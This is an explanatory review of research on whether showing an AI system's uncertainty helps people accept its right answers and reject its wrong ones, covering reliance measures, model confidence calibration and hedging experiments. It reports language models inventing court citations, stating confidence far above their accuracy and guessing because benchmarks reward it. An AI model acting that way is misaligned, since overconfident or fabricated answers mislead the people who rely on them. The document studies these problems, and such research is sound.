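# Does showing an AI system's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately?

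## What would count as success for an uncertainty display?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so their prose gives readers little help in deciding what to believe. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 containing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. To prevent such mistakes, researchers have called for systems that show users when an output may be wrong.

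An AI system can display uncertainty in several ways. Asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, it can hedge, which means weakening the claim with a phrase ("I'm not sure, but I think the Danube is longer"). It can verbalize its confidence ("Yes, and I am 80% sure"), or abstain and reply "I don't know." The interface can add a label, such as an amber tag reading "low confidence", or highlight the doubtful part of a longer answer, for instance by shading the figure for the river's length. Citing earlier research, Kim and colleagues note that numbers and charts are precise but often misread, even by experts, while words are vaguer but people tend to find them more intuitive.

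An uncertainty display might help people accept an AI system's right answers and reject its wrong ones, or it might just make them warier of everything the system produces. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if they count only how many wrong answers people accepted.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In the review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. "Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior," they write, and the behavior can also depend on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues describe the opposite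 case, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

The gap also appears in data on AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so they accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people to decide on a fictional flood-defence budget, first after reading an expert recommendation and again after talking to a chatbot that argued against the experts. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher had less trust in the chatbot's competence but were more likely to follow it.

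People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, one of Lee and See's examples, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers who study AI advice call it overreliance when people accept wrong outputs and underreliance when they reject right ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting, or at least checking, wrong ones.

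Researchers do not all use the term this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a similar definition as common but adds that the literature has not defined the concept well. Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter definition of "appropriate reliance", which requires a person to perform better with the AI than either the person or the AI performs alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for sorting outcomes. The schemes differ, for example, on how to classify a person who starts with the wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. The most traditional scheme counts this as overreliance, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues excludes it because the advice changed nothing.

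The definition should include checking because people outside the laboratory can check an answer, while most experiments let participants only accept or reject it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified users' next messages in 368,644 real exchanges where a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Both reactions were slightly more common when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, with a slight tilt towards asking. These observational logs cannot show that the uncertain wording caused users to ask, or that they were right to do so.

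### The standard experiment and its measures

Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice called the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor. In the short version, the participant sees a question and the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. In the longer version, the participant answers alone before seeing the AI's advice, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis found some multi-step version in 20 of their 22 studies. Kim and colleagues, who tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions, used the short version because they did not expect participants to know the answers unaided.

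Choosing what to measure is harder. Agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is easy to count, but it includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice. Random assignment partly solves this problem. If two randomly assigned groups see the same AI answers and only one group sees hedges, a difference in agreement reflects a difference in reliance. That difference may not be an improvement, though.

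Sixteen of the 22 studies report accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately or which mistakes they made. A participant who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without exercising any judgment.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first guess divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. The measure requires a first guess and is undefined when that guess equals the advice. Its bigger limitation is that it doesn't measure whether the estimate improved. In this example, the weight is 0.5 whether the true answer is 60 and the person moved closer to it, or 20 and they moved further away.

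Trust questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI classifier. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Average trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same with highlighting (4.40) as without it (4.45). But participants who had started with the wrong answer switched to correct advice 39% of the time with highlighting, compared with 30% without it.

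That switching rate is one half of the measure that Schemmer and colleagues propose. They call it relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who starts wrong switches after receiving correct advice. The other half, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases in which a person who starts right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. The measure excludes cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

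In the hotel-review experiment, relative self-reliance was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference well within chance. Without highlighting, participants gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 30% of the time, and a right answer for incorrect advice 28% of the time. They were reluctant to change their answers in either case, and that reluctance alone is enough to produce a good score for resisting bad advice. The 72% is therefore weaker evidence that people could tell when the advice was wrong than Schemmer and colleagues took it to be.

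### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can separate a person's stubbornness from their judgment. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people watching for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse how people take advice.

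Suppose that each AI answer strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves of equal width set side by side. The user accepts every answer that is convincing enough, and the point where acceptance begins is the acceptance threshold. User discrimination is how far apart the curves stand. The usual measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"), which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. In terms of what an experimenter can observe:

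d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is zero, whether they accept most answers or few. Raising their threshold for accepting an answer makes them accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, but doesn't change d′.

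In an invented experiment, users answer yes/no questions with an AI's help, so rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Without a display, they accept 90% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With a display, they accept 80% and 50%. For comparison, the table also includes a better display, which lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 50% but leaves acceptance of right answers at 90%.

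| | No display | With the display | With a better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Accuracy if half of the AI's answers are right | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy if nine in ten are right | 84% | 77% | 86% |

A study of the ordinary display could truthfully report that overreliance fell by 20 percentage points. Almost all of that drop came from users raising their threshold for accepting answers. If d′ had stayed at exactly 0.76, users who accepted 50% of the wrong answers would have accepted about 78% of the right ones. With the display they accepted 80%, so better discrimination added only about two percentage points. Lower overreliance alone is therefore not evidence that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

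When half of the AI's answers are wrong, the display raises users' accuracy from 60% to 65%. When one in ten is wrong, the same display lowers it from 84% to 77%, even though users behave in the same way. The display helps only when more than a third of the answers are wrong. So whether an experiment finds that the display improves accuracy depends partly on the share of wrong answers the experimenter chooses.

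This happens in real studies. The classifier in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that participants saw it be right on exactly half. This was reasonable, because an experiment with two or three wrong answers per person can reveal very little about overreliance. But at 86%, the display in the invented example would lower accuracy by about six points, whereas at 50% it raises accuracy by five. If a study publishes both acceptance rates, readers can recalculate the effect for the mix they expect in practice. The result is still approximate, because people who see many errors may become warier, which may change the rates.

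Mistakes also need not count equally. In the invented example with nine in ten answers right, the display is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about drug doses. Raising people's threshold for accepting answers can therefore be a good goal, but it differs from helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can go too far.

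Evidence on how readily people accept an AI's advice suggests that an uncertainty display could make them too cautious. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer in 80% of cases, so they did well if judged on overreliance alone. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. Those averages work out to a d′ of roughly 0.4, with a threshold on the cautious side. Berger and colleagues calculate that a neutral threshold is best when people and the AI are about equally accurate, and that the threshold should be more lenient the more the AI outperforms the person. In one of their datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. A display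 that made those people more hesitant about all of the AI's advice would have made their decisions less accurate.

People can also become more willing to follow advice in general, which can look like success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance. People followed correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%) but did not override incorrect advice more often (37.7% against 40.0%). The paper warns against reading the higher score as better detection of wrong advice.

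### Measuring reliance as a decision

All of these measures judge people with hindsight. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the person has a 60% chance, following the AI is sensible, even though it will be wrong one time in five. Under the usual definition, following it in those cases counts as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers often trace the losses in these same experiments to AI errors that people accepted, and conclude that people followed it too much.

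Their alternative starts from the cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own. The reliance level is how often the person goes with the AI in those cases. Guo and colleagues then compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores:

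- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person;
- the benchmark, which is what the ideal decision-maker achieves;
- a constrained benchmark, which is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did;
- the participants' actual score.

Suppose these come out at 70, 90, 88 and 75 points. Combining person and AI could then add at most 20 points. Following the AI too often or too seldom loses two of those points (from 90 to 88), or 10% of the possible gain, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it on the wrong questions loses another 13 (from 88 to 75), or 65%, which they call discrimination loss. A display that only made people follow the AI less often could recover at most the two points.

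Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations and suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, which is called discrimination loss. The main analysis overstates this loss because it in effect gives the ideal decision-maker knowledge of how each question turned out, but the conclusions held when Guo and colleagues used a more conservative benchmark.

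The framework also identifies experiments in which no display could have made the person and the AI together clearly better than the AI alone. In a study by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from consulting them.

### What a display can carry

Some displays may help simply by slowing people down. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which charts of the uncertainty in house valuations led participants to think more analytically. Otherwise, a display can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it contains information about which answers are wrong, and a reassuring number can make it hard to notice when that information is missing.

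Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it labels "80% sure" are right, and likewise at every other level. Signal discrimination is how well the displayed uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For hedges and highlighting, which often come without numbers, one can assess targeting, or whether the doubt falls on the outputs that are wrong. Lee and See made a similar distinction about trust, between trust that matches a machine's capability and trust that responds finely to differences in it.

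A system that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every incorrect one. Someone who would be right 70% of the time unaided can still learn from the number that the system is generally less accurate than they are. But the number gives no reason to treat any one answer differently from another. On yes/no questions, a user with no knowledge of the subject can do no better than accept every answer and be right 60% of the time.

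If the system instead labels half of its answers "90% sure" and the other half "30% sure", and both labels are accurate, it is still right 60% of the time overall and still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is now 0.81. The same ignorant user can accept the answers marked 90%, reverse the ones marked 30%, and be right 80% of the time. A system can also separate right answers from wrong ones equally well without being calibrated. If the labels on those same two sets of answers were "99% sure" and "95% sure", the AUROC would still be 0.81. A user who had worked out how accurate each set of answers really was could still be right 80% of the time, but one who believed the labels would accept everything and be right only 60% of the time.

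## How well does a model's stated confidence track whether it is right?

To label an answer "90% sure" or "30% sure", developers can use the probabilities the model computes while writing, measure how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or ask the model how sure it is. These methods differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the numbers come from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters can serve as the model's confidence in each option. If the model gives A 70%, B 20%, C 6% and D 4%, its confidence in A is 70%. When these probabilities are too high overall, engineers can use temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant fitted on separate questions. With a constant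 of 2, the 70% would become about 48%. Temperature scaling improves calibration but adds little information about which answers are wrong.

Token probabilities are harder to use when the model answers in its own words. "Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in several ways. Token probabilities are also harder to use when a model reasons in text before answering, because the reasoning may have largely determined the answer before the model writes it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure uncertainty spread along a chain of reasoning. Many commercial systems do not reveal their token probabilities.

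A developer can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question several times. The answers can differ because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. The developer groups the answers that mean the same thing and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence. Asking ten times costs about ten times as much as asking once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Disagreement like this is a useful warning, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so at least half of the replies agreed on the same wrong number.

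Asking a model to state its confidence is easy and works with any chatbot. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 publications on verbalized confidence and found that most relied on prompting and expressed confidence only as numbers. But a model writes "90%" because those tokens are likely to come next, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the probability of the answer or to how often the model would give the same answer if asked again.

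### What stated confidence measures

Kumaran tested how stated confidence compares with token probabilities. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence on either a scale of ten labelled steps or a scale from 0 to 100. Later, the model was given its answer again and had to either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstain with "I don't know". The prompts did not mention this choice until the model had rated its confidence.

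Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) without reasoning first. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with only 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a labelled scale and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. On MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were 100, although each of the four models got fewer than half of the questions right.

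Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

A simpler explanation for this gap would be that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some cut-off. The rating would then predict abstention better than correctness because abstention depends on it directly. To test this, Kumaran statistically removed from the labelled ratings whatever they shared with the token probabilities. If the simpler explanation were right, only noise should have remained. But the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), though not correctness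 (0.49). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for these four models because their token probabilities were clearly the better guide to it.

The assumption is less certain for the four reasoning models in the study: Gemini 3 Flash preview, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. In four of the seven available comparisons, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence still predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations.

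Across all eight models, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. If the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and 0.65 to a d′ of about 0.5. A user with no other information could not tell right answers from wrong ones any better than this, however good the display.

Getting models to report their internal confidence more accurately might not help much either. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered a SimpleQA question. Their AUROC was 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit to the answer, but only about 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. Combining the two kinds of rating with the token probabilities predicted correctness about as well.

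Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and three sets of factual questions. When a model answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and asked for its confidence again. In some cases the model gave the right answer a much lower confidence than its own wrong one. They compared the model's internal activity in the two versions of these cases and traced most of the difference to a few components, mainly in the middle and later layers. On two of the question sets, cutting fewer than 0.6% of the model's connections removed 74–79% of its internal preference for high numbers over low ones.

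They could also correct the overconfidence by adjusting ten of these components. On questions from PopQA, one of the three sets, one adjustment cut Llama's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.57 to 0.018. But the adjusted confidence may do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After the adjustment, the model's Brier score was 0.161. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that was right 20% of the time and gave "20%" for every answer would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.16. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The gentler version would probably be more useful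 in a display.

### How training distorts the signal

Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model's probabilities towards real frequencies. The model learns to predict text, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If one of two possible continuations occurs 70% of the time, a model that gives it 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, while one that gives it 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. Kalai and colleagues derive a weak form of calibration from this pressure. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the outputs they want.

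A well-calibrated model still makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests of AI models discourage that, typically by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

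They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.9. Developers can build similar scoring rules into training.

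The argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the models' overconfidence results from those tests. It also explains why models guess instead of abstaining better than it explains why they overstate percentages or leave out hedges. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "Nouakchott, 30% sure" the same score as "Nouakchott", so any pressure against the qualifying words must come from elsewhere. The people who rate models' answers are one likely source.

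### Hedges in 2023 and since

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models' confident answers were right more often than their hedged ones, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong. In 2023, they gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. With a standard prompt, at most 5% of replies expressed certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt asked for it, about 65% did. Averaged over all prompts except the standard one, 20% of replies used confident phrases such as "I'm certain" and 14% used hedges. Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

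Zhou and colleagues traced this habit to training on human preferences. In that process, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. The original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers both used more hedges than confident phrases. A later version trained on human preferences used more confident phrases than hedges. An openly available reward model scored plain openings of a reply at 4.03 on average, confident ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

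The evidence from the raters themselves is weaker. In the preference datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Some of this small difference may arise because hedged answers tend to be worse. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatically confident ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people responded to the phrases by inventing an AI agent called Marvin and asking participants in the United States about obscure capital cities. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, nearly 90% when it was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% when it was hedged. People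 therefore treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, and the models of the time rarely hedged unless asked. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because participants had almost no other information.

In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after each of 50 questions. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When Marvin was confident only when right and hedged only when wrong, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. When Marvin gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, they made the right choice 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% after the wording became accurate again. Hedging five right answers did less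 lasting damage. Participants made the right choice 66% of the time while the wording was unreliable and 98% afterwards. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove spammers, which inflates all of these figures.

The 97% reflects what people can do when the confidence signal is perfect. In Marvin's game, relying on 100 of its accurately confident answers would earn 100 points, compared with six points for relying on 100 confident answers from the nine real models, which were right 53% of the time.

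Later studies have found models inconsistent as well as overconfident. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, how confident an answer sounded matched its correctness perfectly, while in others the more confident answers were wrong more often. The models' use of wording that expressed confidence also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation.

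It is hard to say how much the signal has improved since 2023. The figures from Zhou and colleagues work out to an AUROC of about 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones by whether the wording was confident or hedged, which is within the range of 0.51 to 0.77 that Kumaran found in 2026. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and different expressions of confidence. Kumaran's eight models also exclude the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

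### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version included "Express uncertainty" among its guidelines, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully live up to the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report.

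Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". Hedging every answer would not meet this standard. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if Claude gives them to avoid controversy or placate people. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to these ideals.

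Under the constitution, Claude's uncertainty should also be calibrated and based on evidence. Kumaran's results show why this is a separate requirement from matching words to inner confidence. If a model's inner confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, its reports of that confidence can be faithful and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

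## Do hedging words help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

When nobody asks a model how sure it is, its hedges are a weak clue to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and their wording separated the two only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, found no reliable link between hedging and errors in 5,460 free-text answers from four models. An experiment that places hedges at random is therefore more like everyday use than it may seem.

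### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment in September 2023 with 404 people in the United States, recruited through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants answered eight yes/no medical questions. Most lay people would not know the answers, and search engines did not give them directly. Participants could use any source, including their own web searches.

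They were randomly assigned to four groups. One group of 104 saw answers from a fictional "AI system A" without hedges. Another 92 people saw the same answers, but half opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A further 94 saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half of the answers. The remaining 114 had no AI.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine built on a language model. Four were right and four were wrong. The ones that opened with a hedge were chosen at random, so a hedge gave participants no information about whether an answer was right.

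First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came mainly from questions the AI got wrong. Participants who saw first-person hedges answered 47.8% of these correctly, compared with 33.0% for participants who saw no hedges. Accuracy on questions the AI got right barely changed (90.2% against 88.5%).

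The hedges did not undo the harm that the wrong answers caused. People without the AI got 64.7% of the questions that the AI answered wrongly right. Their overall accuracy was 74.2%, slightly above that of the first-person group, and they spent about 1.6 minutes on each question instead of 2.1. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it was wrong half of the time and few people would keep using such a system. If it were right nine times in ten and people behaved in the same way, accuracy would be about 77% without the AI, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges on half of the answers.

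Kim and colleagues do not report d′, which measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can be calculated from their estimates. In the table, "accepted" means a participant's final answer matched the AI's. Participants without the AI never saw its answers, so their figures show how often people gave the same answer as the AI without its influence.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (calculated) |
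|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| – unhedged answers in this group | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 |
| – hedged answers in this group | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| – unhedged answers in this group | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| – hedged answers in this group | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |
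| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

Across whole groups, the first-person hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers dropped to 52% while acceptance of right answers stayed at 90%, and d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, rose from 0.76 to 1.24. If the hedges had only made people warier, acceptance of right answers would have dropped to about 79%.

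Within the first-person group, however, hedges did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants accepted fewer hedged answers than unhedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong, and d′ was about the same for both (1.29 hedged, 1.31 unhedged). One passage in the paper puts acceptance of unhedged right answers at 92.2% instead of 92.9%, which would lower the unhedged d′ to 1.26. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 75.7% on questions with hedged answers and 73.6% on the others. Hedges placed at random should have this effect, because they make people more reluctant to accept an answer but don't help them judge whether it is right.

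In the impersonal group, d′ was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, though the gap may be noise. The effect of an impersonal hedge on people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If half of the AI's answers are right, the figures in the table imply that people's accuracy would be about 66% on questions with impersonal hedges and 64% on those without. If nine in ten are right, it would be about 80% with the hedge and 89% without.

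Hedges that models produce unprompted are slightly more informative than random ones, but rarer. If people reacted to each hedge as the first-person group did, and hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones (the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*), people would accept about 54% of wrong answers instead of 56%, and d′ would rise from 1.31 to 1.33. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different questions and models, but it suggests that such weak and rare signals give users little help.

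### Did the hedges make people check?

The random hedges contained no information about the answers, so any real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones must have come from what participants already knew or looked up. The most likely explanation for the difference between the groups is that the hedges prompted people to check the answers.

Some of the data suggest that hedging prompts people to check answers for themselves. In the first-person group, participants reported basing their final answer on their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the two hedged groups about their experience, 13 said the AI's uncertainty had led them to do their own search, and 11 said it had led them to check the links in the answer.

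Other data fit less well with the idea that checking produced the gain. People's own searches rose from 19.1% in the group without hedges to 27.0% in the group with first-person hedges, but this difference was not significant, and neither was the rise in their reported use of the AI's links. The first-person group also spent no longer on each question than the group without hedges. If checking were the cause, discrimination should have been better on the hedged answers, where people searched more, but it was not.

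The result for unhedged answers is the hardest to explain. For these answers, d′ was 1.31 in the first-person group and 0.76 in the group that saw no hedges, even though both groups read identical text. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people more careful with all of them. The difference could also be due to chance, because the groups had only about 100 people each, everyone answered the same eight questions, and the split between right and wrong AI answers was exploratory. The rise in accuracy is the firmer finding because it was a planned comparison, but its cause is still unclear.

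A pilot study suggests that hedging words lead people to check an answer's source, but it is far too small to settle the matter. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with answers from a custom version of ChatGPT. Each answer had a button that opened its source, and participants could not search elsewhere. They opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not. After looking, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched the content and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

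In that second result, people used the source sensibly. But Sohn and colleagues varied whether the source matched independently of whether the answer was right, so a correct answer could come with an unrelated source. They do not report how often people in the pilot accepted right and wrong answers, so we cannot tell whether the extra checking improved people's decisions.

### Who is unsure?

Kim and colleagues conclude that perspective matters, because first-person hedges had significant effects on agreement and accuracy and impersonal ones did not. Agreement was 77.6% and accuracy 67.9% with impersonal hedges, both between the figures for no hedges and first-person hedges. But neither measure differed significantly when they compared the two hedged groups directly.

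Reactions to individual answers suggest, if anything, the opposite. An impersonal hedge significantly lowered agreement with the hedged answer, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop with a first-person hedge, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" makes people reject more answers than "It's not clear".

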